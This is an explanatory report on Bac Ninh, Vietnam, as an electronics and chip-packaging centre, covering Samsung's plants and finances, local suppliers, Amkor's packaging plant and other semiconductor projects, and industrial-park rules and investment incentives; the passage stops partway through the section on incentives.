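# Bac Ninh, Vietnam: Samsung's Electronics Base and a Centre for Chip Packaging

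## Bac Ninh and Samsung's electronics plants

Bac Ninh is a city of about four million people in northern Vietnam, east and north-east of Hanoi, and one of the country's main centres of electronics manufacturing. It borders Hanoi, the port city of Hai Phong, Quang Ninh, Hung Yen, Lang Son and Thai Nguyen. Bac Ninh is one of Vietnam's nine centrally run cities, which rank with provinces and answer directly to the national government. It covers 4,713 square kilometres and includes 54 rural communes as well as 45 urban wards, according to *Quang Ninh and Bac Ninh becomes centrally-run cities* (2026) from VGP, the Vietnamese government's news service.

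Bac Ninh became a centrally run city on 20 September 2026, after all 480 members taking part in a National Assembly vote on 24 August supported the change (Lý Hà, 2026, *Resolution passed to upgrade Bac Ninh to centrally-run city status*). The vote did not change its boundaries. The more important change for comparing statistics came on 1 July 2025, when the old province of Bac Ninh merged with its larger neighbour, Bac Giang, according to The Investor's *Korean chaebol Samsung's revenue makes up 13% of Vietnam's GDP in 2024*. The merged province kept the name Bac Ninh.

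The old province had about 1.5 million people in 2024, less than half of today's total, so any figure for "Bac Ninh" from before the July 2025 merger covers a much smaller territory. Samsung's plants all stood in the old Bac Ninh, so the merger lowered the company's share of the province's industry even though no factory had opened or closed.

### The production chain

Making a phone takes five broad steps, and different companies usually carry them out in different countries. Engineers design the chips and the device. Fabrication plants make the chips' circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. Packaging and testing plants cut the wafers into dies, connect and enclose each die, and test the finished chips. Other factories make the remaining components, such as screens, camera modules and casings. In final assembly, workers and machines put the parts together.

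Bac Ninh is strongest in final assembly, with Samsung's phones and Canon's printers. Its factories also make components, especially screens, and Amkor and several other firms package and test chips there. Bac Ninh has no wafer fabrication, though local usage can obscure this. Báo Bắc Ninh's *Bac Ninh emerges as northern Vietnam's leading hub for electronics* (2026) calls Amkor's plant the company's largest "chip production base", but the plant packages and tests chips. The same newspaper describes chip manufacturing in the fuller sense as an aim of the development strategy. As for design, Việt Nam News' *Samsung marks 30 years of growth and innovation in Việt Nam* notes that Samsung's largest research and development centre in South-East Asia, opened in 2022, is in Hanoi.

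### Samsung's arrival and growth

Samsung entered Vietnam in the mid-1990s and obtained a licence in 2008 for a phone factory at Yen Phong in Bac Ninh. Production began in April 2009. Samsung later opened a second phone complex in neighbouring Thai Nguyen, and by mid-2025 the factories in the two provinces had made two billion phones, according to The Hanoi Times' *Samsung Vietnam produces two billion phones in 16 years*. A year later their cumulative exports reached $500 billion. Samsung Electronics' chief executive, Roh Tae-moon, gave that figure to Vietnam's prime minister in August 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Samsung's exports reach $500 billion, plans expanded R&D investment in Vietnam* (2026). Neither total includes a separate figure for Bac Ninh.

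Most figures that Samsung and the government quote have this problem or a worse one, because they cover all six of Samsung's factories in Vietnam. The group's accounts are more useful because they list four Vietnamese manufacturing companies separately. Two are in Bac Ninh: Samsung Electronics Vietnam, which makes phones, and Samsung Display Vietnam, which makes screens. *Samsung's four factories in Vietnam generate $3.53bln in profit* (Hạ Chi, 2026) gives the revenue for 2025. *Lợi nhuận nhà máy lớn nhất của Samsung tại Việt Nam* (Trí Đức, 2026) gives the results for January to September 2026 in Vietnamese dong (VND).

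| Company | Place and main products | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue, Jan–Sept 2026 (change on a year earlier) | Net profit, Jan–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics Vietnam | Bac Ninh: phones | $16.0bn | VND 395.5 trillion (+17.6%) | VND 27.3 trillion |
| Samsung Display Vietnam | Bac Ninh: screens | $13.5bn | VND 289.9 trillion (+19.9%) | VND 13.3 trillion |
| Samsung Electronics Vietnam Thai Nguyen | Thai Nguyen: phones | $24.9bn | VND 677.8 trillion (+31.3%) | VND 41.8 trillion |
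| Samsung Electronics HCMC CE Complex | Ho Chi Minh City: televisions and appliances | about $5.3bn | VND 118.7 trillion (+15.5%) | VND 7.5 trillion |

The 2025 figure for Ho Chi Minh City is Hạ Chi's total of $59.7 billion minus the other three figures. Hai Yen (2026), in *Samsung's 4 major Vietnam plants post 12% profit hike in 2025*, puts the total at $62.1 billion. The two journalists' profit figures also differ by about 4%, so they probably converted the same amounts in Korean won at different exchange rates.

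Bac Ninh's two companies accounted for about half of the combined revenue in 2025 and 46% in the first nine months of 2026, when Thai Nguyen grew faster. In those nine months, the phone company had revenue of roughly $15 billion and the display company $11 billion. Their sum probably overstates the business somewhat, since a screen that goes into a Samsung phone assembled nearby counts in both companies' revenue. The third quarter was weaker than the nine months as a whole. Sales still rose, but by Trí Đức's figures profit fell from the same quarter of 2025 by 11.7% at the phone company and 21.9% at the display company.

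Samsung's export figures exist only for Vietnam as a whole. Samsung exported $65 billion from Vietnam in 2022, when about half of its smartphones came from there, according to VnExpress' *Samsung Vietnam exports $65B in 2022*. Exports fell to $55.7 billion in 2023, according to The Investor, and to around $54 billion in 2024, according to Guarascio, Vu and colleagues (2025) in *What Samsung and Vietnam stand to lose in Trump's tariff war*. They have since recovered. Samsung reported $28 billion for the first half of 2025, and Kim (2026) quotes a Samsung Vietnam manager's figure of about $39 billion for January to July 2026. If that pace holds, 2026 will end slightly above 2022. Samsung's Vietnamese companies now make more than half of its smartphones, Hai Yen reports. Yet Samsung's share of Vietnam's exports fell from 16% in 2023 to 12.2% in the first seven months of 2026, because other exporters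 grew faster.

Samsung had invested $24 billion in Vietnam by the end of 2025. Báo Bắc Ninh reports that nearly $11 billion of Samsung's investment is in the Yen Phong I Industrial Park alone. That figure may be registered capital, the sum written into a project's licence, which a company can spend over many years or never spend in full. Báo Long An (2025) reports that Samsung has 90,000 Vietnamese employees across the whole country.

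Samsung's large new chip projects in Vietnam are going to Thai Nguyen. Samsung Electronics is working on a plant there to test memory chips, at a planned cost of about $3.9 billion in two phases, according to Trí Đức. In October 2026 a sister company, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, announced a further $1.85 billion to expand its production in Thai Nguyen of packaging substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the circuit board beneath it (Vietnam Investment Review, *Samsung Electro-Mechanics to add $1.85 billion semiconductor investment in Thai Nguyen*, 2026). Officials often mention Thai Nguyen and Bac Ninh together, so this investment is easily mistaken for one in Bac Ninh.

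### Export value and local value added

Revenue and exports are poor measures of what Bac Ninh earns from its electronics plants. Export value is the price of goods as they leave the country, including the cost of everything the exporter bought to make them. Local value added is the part of that price that comes from local work and capital. It consists of wages, profits, taxes and wear on equipment at the exporting factory and its local suppliers. An imported camera module, for example, adds to a phone's export value but not to local value added.

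A hypothetical phone illustrates the difference. Suppose it leaves a Bac Ninh factory at $250 and contains $200 worth of parts and materials, and that the factory buys as Japanese companies in Vietnam do. Those companies get 38.1% of their supplies inside the country and 18.3% from Vietnamese-owned firms, according to a survey by the Japanese trade agency JETRO cited in Báo Đầu tư's *FDI hơn 52 tỷ USD, Bắc Ninh tìm lời giải* (2026). Samsung's purchasing may be quite different.

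On these assumptions, about $124 worth of parts come from abroad and about $76 worth from suppliers in Vietnam, but only $37 of that $76 comes from Vietnamese-owned suppliers. The assembly factory adds $50. The suppliers import materials too, so Vietnam's value added is between $50 and $126 of the $250 export. Bac Ninh's share is smaller if some of the suppliers are in other provinces.

Bac Ninh's industrial output in the first half of 2026 was about VND 1.6 quadrillion ($60.8 billion), according to Báo Bắc Ninh. Gross regional domestic product (GRDP), which measures value added in every sector, including farming and services, was $5,852 per head in 2025, according to VGP, or roughly $23 billion for the whole population. Six months of industrial output was therefore worth more than two and a half times a full year of value added across the economy. Part of the gap is double counting, because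 output statistics include a screen once when it leaves the display plant and again inside the phone. The rest is what Bac Ninh's firms bought from outside the province.

This also explains why Bac Ninh could rank first in Vietnam for exports in 2025 (Kim Dung and Vu Phuong, 2026, *Bac Ninh strives to attract global FDI flows*) while its GRDP per head was only 1.16 times the national average. The merger with Bac Giang also lowered the province's average. Some of the value added does not stay in the province. Samsung's phone company in Bac Ninh made a net profit of about 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which counts towards Bac Ninh's GRDP but belongs to the Korean parent.

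The Investor's headline put Samsung's 2024 revenue at 13% of Vietnam's GDP. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure compares sales with value added, so Samsung's contribution to GDP must be far smaller than 13%.

### Vietnamese firms in the supply chain

More local suppliers would raise local value added even if Samsung made no more phones. Tier-1 suppliers sell directly to Samsung, and tier-2 suppliers sell to tier-1 firms. Foreign companies can be in either tier, so a part bought in Vietnam may still come from a nearby factory owned by a Korean or Chinese company.

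Very few Vietnamese firms in Bac Ninh have reached tier 1. At a business forum in Bac Ninh on 19 June 2026, Đặng Đình Chính, chairman of the tier-1 Samsung supplier FMP Holding, said that only a handful of local firms could sell directly to the big foreign manufacturers, and that the gap would widen without a breakthrough. In Báo Đầu tư's *Doanh nghiệp nội đặt Bắc Ninh trước bài toán mới* (2026), he attributed the small number to local firms' shortcomings in quality standards, skilled staff, management and the capacity to fill large orders.

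This is one businessman's impression, which leaves out tier 2, and he gave it while arguing for more public support. But the customers have similar complaints. In the JETRO survey, 58.9% of Japanese companies in Vietnam said they lacked local producers of materials, and 54.4% said local suppliers' quality and technical ability were insufficient. More encouragingly, the 18.3% bought from Vietnamese-owned firms was the highest share JETRO had recorded.

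Bac Ninh, the Ministry of Industry and Trade and Samsung have run a programme on this problem since September 2020. Samsung sends specialists into Vietnamese factories, where they rework the production process, look for the causes of defects and help the firms install sensors that monitor the machines in real time. According to Việt Nam News' *Bắc Ninh and Samsung launch new business support programme* (2026), the specialists worked on the production floors of seven firms in 2020 and 2021, and from 2022 they advised 16 firms on "smart factories" in 19 rounds of consultancy. Smart factories are plants that managers run on live digital data.

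The partners renewed the programme for 2026–30 on 2 July 2026, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Bắc Ninh và Samsung tiếp tục đồng hành phát triển doanh nghiệp* (2026). Việt Nam News reported the renewal in English only in October. The new phase continues the smart-factory work and adds consultancy on designing and making moulds, the tools that shape plastic and metal parts.

That makes at most 23 firms in Bac Ninh over five years. It is unclear how many later won orders, because Việt Nam News reports only that "several" joined Samsung's supply chain.

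The national figures have the same weakness, because they count firms that received advice. Cha Ji Ho, who runs Samsung Vietnam's purchasing centre, said in October 2026 that the company had advised 379 Vietnamese firms on production between 2015 and 2021 and 96 on smart factories since 2022, according to Báo Đầu tư's *Samsung mong muốn hợp tác “rộng hơn”, “sâu hơn”* (2026). Bac Ninh's target for 2030 is much more demanding. The province wants at least 700 firms making parts and materials for industry, with about 60% of the domestic ones meeting international management standards and officially supplying large corporations.

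At the June forum, local businesses asked for more than consultancy. Chính wanted a supplier-development programme run by the province, a digital platwhere Vietnamese and foreign companies could find each other, and training based on employers' needs. He also suggested that local firms make use of the Vietnamese managers and engineers whom foreign companies have trained over thirty years. Hoàng Hữu Thắng of Intech Group wanted help for private firms to move from contract work into developing their own products. Tuổi Trẻ's *Tỉnh có hiện diện của Samsung, Foxconn, Amkor* (2026) adds proposals for a scheme to test new business models under relaxed rules and for a start-up investment fund.

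In August the province promised local firms help with procedures, tax, technology and staff, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Bắc Ninh tạo 'bệ phóng' cho doanh nghiệp nội địa* (2026). The same month the prime minister, Le Minh Hung, asked Samsung to seek out local suppliers and buy more from them. Both are statements of intent. Samsung's renewed consultancy programme addresses quality, but it cannot assure small firms of orders, and they need some assurance before they can pay for the capacity that large orders require.

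### Dependence on Samsung and on foreign firms

Critics of Bac Ninh's model object to the province's dependence on one company and, separately, to its dependence on foreign companies in general.

The first criticism is weaker than Samsung's fame suggests. Subtracting the third quarter from Trí Đức's nine-month figures gives the two Bac Ninh companies revenue of about VND 428 trillion in the first half of 2026. That is roughly 27% of industrial output, which was VND 1.6 quadrillion. The estimate is crude because company revenue and statistical output are not quite the same, and it leaves out suppliers that depend on Samsung's orders.

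Samsung's share is lower by other measures. Its $11 billion at Yen Phong is about a fifth of the $52.5 billion in foreign capital that investors had registered in Bac Ninh by September 2026. Bac Ninh's industrial zones employ about 568,000 people, according to Kim Dung and Vu Phuong. Samsung's 90,000 Vietnamese employees, not all of whom work in Bac Ninh, equal less than a sixth of that workforce.

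The other large employers include Canon, which makes printers at Que Vo, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer Foxconn, and two Chinese electronics makers, Goertek and Luxshare. Investors from 42 countries and territories have projects in Bac Ninh. Some of this variety came from the merger with Bac Giang, where Luxshare had its main plants, rather than from new investment. Samsung is still growing too. Its two companies' sales rose by 17.6% and 19.9% in the first nine months of 2026, while Bac Ninh's industrial output as a whole rose by 16.2% in the first half. Bac Ninh is well short of being a company town, but it is seriously exposed to Samsung, which accounts for about a quarter of its industrial output and whose exports from Vietnam fell by 14% between 2022 and 2023.

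The evidence supports the second charge. An official of the Bac Ninh Industrial Zones Authority told Kim Dung and Vu Phuong that foreign firms produced over 80% of industrial output in 2025. The true share may be higher, since Báo Bắc Ninh's figures for the first half of 2026 attribute more than VND 1.5 quadrillion of about 1.6 quadrillion, or some 94%, to foreign firms. Vietnam as a whole also relies heavily on foreign firms. They shipped $171.5 billion of the country's $215.7 billion in exports from January to May 2026, nearly 80%, according to the General Department of Customs' *Statistics of Main Exports by Month* (2026).

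Foxconn, Goertek, Luxshare and Canon protect Bac Ninh against a bad year at Samsung or a decision by Samsung to move production elsewhere. They offer much less protection against a general fall in demand for electronics. Most of them also tend to buy parts from suppliers they already know abroad rather than from local firms. In the first half of 2026, foreign firms' output grew by 16.59% and total output by 16.17%, so domestic firms' share of output fell slightly further.

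## Chip packaging and testing in Bac Ninh

Amkor Technology, which runs Bac Ninh's largest chip plant, is an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT), meaning that it packages and tests chips for other companies. Its customers design the chips, get the wafers from a fabrication plant and send them to Amkor, usually keeping ownership of the silicon throughout. Amkor's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US regulators, covers most of the steps that follow.

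### How a plant packages a chip

A wafer reaches the packaging plant with many copies of the same circuit, called dies, often hundreds or thousands of them. The plant can test the dies on arrival so that it doesn't waste materials packaging ones that don't work. A machine called a prober touches each die's contacts with fine needles while a tester sends signals through the needles.

Next, a grinder thins the wafer from the back. Fabrication plants need thick wafers that won't break in handling, but phones need thin chips, especially when several dies are stacked. Diamond saws cooled by running water then cut the wafer into separate dies.

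A bare die is fragile, and its contacts are too small and too close together for an ordinary circuit board, so the plant fixes each die to a carrier that spreads the connections out. The carrier is either a leadframe, which is a thin piece of metal with legs, or a substrate with several layers of wiring.

Plants connect the die to the carrier in two main ways. In wire bonding, the older and cheaper method, the die lies face up and a machine runs very thin gold or copper wires from the die's contacts to the carrier. In flip-chip connection, the plant deposits small metal bumps on the wafer before cutting it, turns each die face down, and melts the bumps onto the substrate. The bumps can cover the whole face of the die, whereas wires usually start from its edges, so a flip chip can have more and shorter connections.

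The plant then moulds resin around the die to protect it from damp and knocks. Many packages also get rows of solder balls underneath, which a phone factory later uses to attach the packages to circuit boards.

The finished chips then go through more tests. In a burn-in test, the plant runs them at high temperature and voltage so that weak ones fail before they reach customers. A system-level test runs the chip much as the final product would and catches faults that simpler tests miss.

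### What makes packaging "advanced"

Traditional packaging puts one die in one case, while advanced packaging joins several dies or components closely in one unit, or uses very dense connections. The most important type in Bac Ninh is system-in-package (SiP), which combines chips with other parts in a single module. A phone's radio module, for instance, may hold several chips along with filters, capacitors, inductors and even an antenna. High-speed machines place the small parts on a substrate around the dies, and the plant then moulds them together as one piece. The work resembles assembling a miniature circuit board. SiP modules save space, so they are common in phones, watches and earphones.

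Packages for AI processors are also called "advanced", but they need different equipment. In one design, 2.5D, a processor and stacks of fast memory sit side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with much finer wiring than a substrate. Another design, high-density fan-out (HDFO), links the dies with thin layers of fine wiring and can replace or simplify the substrate.

The word "advanced" is therefore a poor guide to what a plant does. Amkor classes all its flip-chip, memory and wafer-level work as "Advanced Products", which made up 82.8% of its sales in 2025. It is fair to call the Bac Ninh plant an advanced packaging plant, since SiP meets the definition, but that does not mean it can package an AI processor.

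### Amkor's plant at Yen Phong II-C

Amkor held the opening ceremony for its plant in the Yen Phong II-C industrial park on 11 October 2023, some time before large-scale production began. In its accounts, Amkor dates the opening to 2024 and describes the plant in 2025 as still in the "early stages of high-volume manufacturing". The company has its headquarters in Arizona but more factory space in South Korea than anywhere else. VietnamPlus' *Amkor Technology inaugurates factory in Bac Ninh province* called it South Korean, as is common in Vietnam.

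The first phase was to cost $520 million according to VietnamPlus, or $529 million according to the Bac Ninh provincial government's *Bac Ninh promotes semiconductor cooperation with Amkor Group in Incheon* (2026). In July 2024 the province amended Amkor's investment certificate and raised the registered capital to $1.6 billion. *Amkor eyes further expansion in Bac Ninh province* (Hai Yen, 2026) presents the increase as a sign of confidence that came sooner than planned. It may have come early, but when the plant opened, VietnamPlus had already reported a planned total of $1.6 billion by 2035.

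Amkor's accounts suggest that it had spent less than half the registered capital by the end of 2025. The company then valued its buildings and equipment in Vietnam at $517.8 million, up from $471.6 million a year earlier. These values are net of depreciation, so the original outlay was higher. If the Vietnamese assets lost value at the company's average rate, about 17% a year, Amkor had spent roughly $700 million. That estimate is crude, and some of the machines may have come from other Amkor plants. *Bắc Ninh targets higher-value segments of semiconductor supply chain* (Vietnam News, 2026) gives a much higher figure of $1.6 billion for the amount already invested.

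The plant's finances improved during 2025. According to LSEG's *Q4 2025 Amkor Technology Inc Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of Amkor's 9 February investor call, the cost of building up production in Vietnam reduced the company's gross margin for the year by 0.9 percentage points, or about $60 million. The plant broke even in the fourth quarter. In September 2026, Amkor told Vietnam News that the plant's output had doubled in a year. The company is raising capacity to about 3.6 billion units a year.

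On the February call, Amkor's finance chief, Megan Faust, described the plant's products simply as SiP. Amkor doesn't publish a list of the plant's customers. In 2025, Apple accounted for 29.8% of Amkor's total sales and Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, for 11.1%. SiP modules brought in $3.08 billion, or 46% of the total. Some of the modules from Bac Ninh probably go into Apple products, but Amkor has not confirmed this.

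Vietnam News reports that Amkor employs more than 2,000 people in Bac Ninh, while VietnamPlus mentioned about 10,000 at full capacity. The plant has nearly 12% of Amkor's floor space worldwide but only about 7% of its staff. This may partly be because newer plants need fewer workers, but the building probably also has a good deal of unused space.

Amkor has so far only talked about expanding further. On 24 April 2026 a delegation led by Bac Ninh's Communist Party secretary, Nguyen Hong Thai, visited Amkor in Incheon, South Korea. Lee Jin An, whom the provincial government calls general director of the Amkor Group, told the visitors that the company would continue to study and expand its investment. (Amkor's chief executive is Kevin Engel.) Neither the provincial government nor Hai Yen reports an amount or a date.

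### Is it the world's largest?

Amkor's property records contradict Báo Bắc Ninh's claim that the plant is the company's largest base. They also make it very unlikely that the plant is the largest of its kind in the world, though local accounts sometimes describe it that way. The plant has 1,467,000 square feet of space (about 136,000 square metres), while Amkor has 4,481,000 square feet in South Korea, a little over three times as much. If the South Korean space is in three plants or fewer, at least one of them must be larger than the Bac Ninh plant. The first phase of Amkor's new site in Arizona will also be larger, at about 1.8 million square feet. Amkor is only the second-largest OSAT in the world, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Amkor*, a page of summaries from the Taiwanese technology newspaper.

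Hai Yen makes the narrower claim that the $1.6 billion licence made this the largest semiconductor plant in Vietnam. That is plausible by registered capital, but Intel has spent more on its packaging and testing plant in Ho Chi Minh City. Intel opened that plant in 2010 and announced in January 2021 that it had invested $1.5 billion there, about twice the estimate above for Amkor.

Measured by number of chips instead, Amkor's operation looks larger than Intel's, but the comparison is misleading. Intel had shipped just over two billion units from Ho Chi Minh City by the end of 2020, its first ten years, while Amkor is building capacity for 3.6 billion a year. Intel's units include computer processors, which are larger and far more valuable than most phone modules.

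### Where Amkor packages chips for AI data centres

No public source reports that AI data-centre processors are packaged in Bac Ninh. Amkor has not explicitly ruled this out, but all its announcements about this work point to other sites.

On the February call, Engel described two HDFO programmes for central processors in AI data centres, which Amkor's Korean team would bring into high-volume production in the second half of 2026. He said the company was meeting current demand for this kind of packaging with production in South Korea and a little in Taiwan. The year's equipment budget was going to HDFO and testing in South Korea and to extra capacity in Taiwan. Engel did not mention new equipment for Vietnam.

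| Amkor location | Floor space (square feet) | Net value of plant and equipment, end of 2025 | Role in Amkor's recent plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4,481,000 | $2,098m | AI data-centre packaging; main research centre |
| Vietnam (Bac Ninh) | 1,467,000 | $518m | SiP |
| Taiwan | 1,173,000 | $353m | Some AI-related capacity |
| Arizona | about 1,800,000 in first phase, under construction | $106m (all US assets) | Advanced packaging and testing from 2028 |

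Amkor's larger investments since then have also gone elsewhere. In September 2026 it raised the planned cost of its Arizona campus to about $12 billion, more than seven times its registered capital in Bac Ninh. It has a ten-year agreement to work on advanced packaging in Arizona with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most of the world's leading AI chips. In October Amkor broke ground on an expansion in Gwangju, South Korea, tripling the planned investment to 3 trillion won (about $2 billion), according to EconoTimes' *Amkor Triples Investment in Gwangju Chip Packaging to 3 Trillion Won* (2026). The new building is for AI and accelerated computing, according to Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026).

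The AI boom indirectly helps to fill Amkor's Bac Ninh plant by displacing phone and watch modules from South Korea. Amkor is moving this SiP production to Vietnam, and Engel told investors that the move would free Korean factory space for HDFO and testing. Although packaging a storage chip is a different job from packaging a processor that trains AI models, some of Bac Ninh's chips may still end up in data centres, since manufacturers also use SiP modules in solid-state drives and servers need large amounts of ordinary memory.

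### Hana Micron, Micro Commercial Components and FPT

The second-largest chip investor is Hana Micron, a South Korean OSAT that works mainly on memory chips. Its subsidiary Hana Micron Vina, which has a registered investment of $669 million, packages and tests chips at the Van Trung Industrial Park. Vietnam News reports that it is increasing production there. Like Luxshare's plant, this one was in Bac Giang until that province merged with Bac Ninh.

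Micro Commercial Components, which specialises in diodes, transistors and similar parts, has a $115 million project. These semiconductors switch or control electric current. Every charger and power supply needs them, but each does a single simple job, unlike a processor.

FPT, a Vietnamese technology group best known for software, began trial operations at a much smaller plant on 3 November 2026. The plant occupies 1,600 square metres in Yen Phong II-C, the same park as Amkor's, and has six lines designed to handle up to 300 million chips a year, according to Tuoi Tre News' *300-million-chip testing plant enters trial operations in Vietnam* (2026). That maximum is a twelfth of the capacity Amkor is building.

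FPT is beginning with testing. Machines called handlers place the chips in automatic testers, which check that they work and how well they perform. The handlers then sort the good chips from the bad. Engineers also expose chips to sudden temperature changes, long periods of heat, and heat combined with humidity to find out how durable they are. The first commercial order is from a South Korean semiconductor company. Packaging is to follow in a later phase (Hsiao, 2026, *FPT starts chip-testing plant trials in northern Vietnam, plans packaging expansion*), though news reports already call the site a testing and packaging plant.

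FPT's project has a registered capital of VND 50 billion, or about $1.9 million, which is a small sum for six test lines. According to Amkor's annual report, testing generally needs more capital than packaging, and customers sometimes lend an OSAT their own test machines. FPT may have a similar arrangement, or it may have spent more than the amount on its licence.

FPT's plant matters mainly because a Vietnamese company owns it. Some of the plant's staff spent years at Intel's factory in Ho Chi Minh City. Đặng Đình Chính recommended this kind of hiring at the June forum. FPT also plans to use the site to train more engineers.

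### 33 projects and the word "hub"

Officials often support the description of Bac Ninh as a semiconductor hub by citing 33 projects with $2.74 billion of registered capital. These figures come from the province's science and technology department, and *Bac Ninh attracts over $2.7 bln into semiconductor industry* (Khanh Chi, 2026) names six of the projects.

| Project | Registered capital | Share of total |
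|---|---|---|
| Amkor Technology Vietnam | $1,600m | 58% |
| Hana Micron Vina | $669m | 24% |
| Micro Commercial Components | $115m | 4% |
| Hana Micron Vietnam | $37m | 1% |
| Synergie Cad Vietnam | $21m | 1% |
| FPT | $2m | under 0.1% |
| All other projects | about $297m | 11% |

Amkor alone accounts for about 58% of the $2.74 billion total, and the six named projects for about 89%. The other projects average $11 million each. Amkor had probably spent less than half of its $1.6 billion by the end of 2025, so around a third of the total was money it still planned to spend over the following decade.

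Only six of the 33 projects are in semiconductors and semiconductor materials. The other 27 make equipment and components for the industry, and a firm that makes trays, tools or metal parts for a chip plant does not package chips. The six projects in the table may not be the six that the department counts in this group. For example, the French company Synergie Cad makes the boards that connect chips to test machines, which the department could reasonably count as equipment.

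Chip packaging is also a small employer by local standards. Bac Ninh has about 1,282 electronics companies with nearly 482,000 workers, and Amkor's staff of just over 2,000 make up less than 0.5 per cent of that workforce. Vũ Phương Thảo, deputy director of the provincial finance department, told Vietnam News that Bac Ninh was still at an early stage, with most of its chip industry in packaging and testing and too few designers and researchers. The plan for 2030 includes a target of one or two chip design companies, which suggests there is little design work now.

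Bac Ninh is a chip-packaging hub in the sense that it has two large packaging plants and a growing number of small ones around them. But "hub" usually also implies that firms buy from each other, hire each other's engineers and start new companies. FPT has recruited engineers from Intel, though they came from the other end of the country. There is much less evidence that firms buy from each other. Materials cost Amkor 55% of its sales revenue worldwide in 2025 and labour only 10%, so local purchases could matter more to Bac Ninh than wages. But Amkor buys most of its materials from a limited group of suppliers and negotiates prices with them worldwide, which makes it hard for a new Vietnamese firm to win its business. Neither the province nor Amkor has published how much the plant buys locally.

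Penang, in Malaysia, is the region's best-known example of the fuller kind of hub. Intel opened a plant there in 1972, and the state now has chip designers and locally founded makers of test machines as well as packaging plants. Bac Ninh is far behind Penang in the number and variety of its firms, with two companies holding about 84% of its registered chip capital. Amkor has more than three times as much floor space in Bac Ninh as in the whole of Malaysia, and its plant and equipment in Vietnam are worth $518 million, against $47 million in Malaysia, but one company's property is a poor measure of a hub's overall development.

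## Industrial parks, incentives and digital government

Amkor and FPT both have plants at Yen Phong II-C, an industrial park rather than a special zone for chips. The park covers about 219 hectares, and Amkor's site takes up 23 of them, according to Invest Vietnam's *Yen Phong Industrial Park, Bac Ninh Successfully Attracted Amkor Investors*. A park's legal type affects which incentives its tenants can get and who approves them.

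### Types of park

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Investment* (2025) defines an industrial park as an area with fixed boundaries that specialises in making industrial goods and providing services for industry. This definition allows for almost any kind of factory, whether it makes chips or clothes.

A high-tech park focuses more on research. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on High Technology* (2025) describes it as a place for research, innovation, support for new companies and the commercial use of advanced technology. High-tech parks can still contain large factories, such as Intel's packaging and testing plant in Ho Chi Minh City.

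A concentrated digital technology zone is for companies that develop or make digital products, including those that package and test chips. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 354/2025/ND-CP on concentrated digital technology zones* (2025) sets a minimum size of 5 hectares, or 1 hectare for zones that only handle software and digital services. Each zone needs at least two independent sources of electricity. An existing park can convert if at least 2,000 digital-industry staff work there and make up at least 60% of its workforce. Amkor alone might employ 2,000 such staff at Yen Phong II-C, but the 60% share would depend on the other tenants.

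The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) gives these zones the investment incentives meant for the country's most disadvantaged areas, even in a rich industrial region like Bac Ninh.

Trần, in *Finding a breakthrough direction*, put the number of industrial parks with investment approval in Bac Ninh at 35 in August 2026, and Báo Bắc Ninh's *Bac Ninh* (2026) put it at nearly 40 a few weeks later. Some of these parks may not be open yet, because approval comes before construction.

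Bac Ninh has also approved a "concentrated IT park" of nearly 259 hectares, according to *Bac Ninh aims to become Vietnam's hub for the semiconductor and high-tech* (Kim and Vu, 2026). Concentrated IT zone is the old name for a concentrated digital technology zone. Such a zone is legally established on the day the authorities approve its investment plan, which can be before construction starts. The developer has three years from receiving the cleared land to finish the roads, drains and other infrastructure.

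Bac Ninh still intends to develop "high-tech industrial parks", and its plans also include free trade zones, according to Việt Nam News' *Bắc Ninh plans to transform industrial hub into Việt Nam's semiconductor centre* (2026). An earlier plan, from February 2025, included two zones for research and training, of 200 and 500 hectares, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam's future innovation hub*.

### From a site to production

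A foreign company that wants to build a chip plant usually starts by leasing a plot from the developer of an industrial park. It also registers the project with Bac Ninh's industrial zones authority, which issues an investment registration certificate stating the registered capital.

Since 1 March 2026, investors in all three types of park have been able to choose "special investment procedures", unless the project needs separate approval of its investment policy, according to LuatVietnam's *The English translation of the 2025 Law on Investment is newly published*. An earlier version, introduced in 2025, let investors promise in writing to meet environmental, building and fire-safety standards instead of getting several approvals in advance. Officials would check compliance later.

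Projects that need policy approval no longer have to get it revised just because their capital changes by 20% or more, according to Invest Vietnam's *Starting from March 1, 2026, the 2025 Investment Law*. Amkor roughly tripled its registered capital in 2024, before this change, which was an increase far above the 20% threshold.

The plant next needs electricity, water and drainage. The park's developer normally brings these to the edge of the plot, but the electricity comes from the national grid, which Bac Ninh does not control.

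Environmental approval matters for chip packaging mainly because plating, which coats metal contacts in chemical baths, produces contaminated water. In February 2025 Amkor applied to raise its capacity from 420 million units a year to 3.6 billion. The expansion included plating lines, equipment to pre-treat their wastewater, and systems to clean the plant's exhaust air. Invest Vietnam expected stable production at the expanded plant from October 2025, but in September 2026 Amkor was still working towards 3.6 billion units a year.

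Some incentives require a high-tech certificate. Until July 2026, only the Ministry of Science and Technology could issue one. KPMG's *New law on high technology and guiding decree* (2026) explains that provincial departments now certify manufacturers of high-tech products and many smaller "high-tech enterprises", which also do research. The ministry still certifies those with VND 6 trillion (about $230 million) or more in capital and any that seek the top incentives.

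| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Setting up a high-tech park | Bac Ninh's People's Committee, its executive |
| Approving a digital technology zone that a company pays for | Chair of the People's Committee |
| Investment certificate for a plant in an industrial park | Bac Ninh's industrial zones authority |
| High-tech certificate | Bac Ninh's science department or the national ministry |
| Cash support from the local budget | Bac Ninh's People's Council, its elected assembly |
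| Tax rates, rules on land rent, national support fund | National Assembly and central government |

Becoming a centrally run city has not yet changed this division much. Bac Ninh keeps the special policies it had as a province, and the government has proposed further powers over investment, budgets and land in a planned Urban Development Law, according to VietNamNet.

### Incentives for chip companies

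Vietnam's standard corporate tax rate is 20%. Digital and chip projects with at least VND 6 trillion of investment can pay 5% for 37 years, with no tax for six years and a 50% reduction for a further period, according to the Vietnamese chamber of commerce, VCCI (2025). Amkor's and Hana Micron Vina's projects both meet the investment threshold, but that alone does not guarantee the rate.

The National Assembly's digital technology law sets no tax rates or land rents of its own. It makes chip packaging and testing eligible for incentives whose size depends on the tax and land laws. Its other provisions are more specific:

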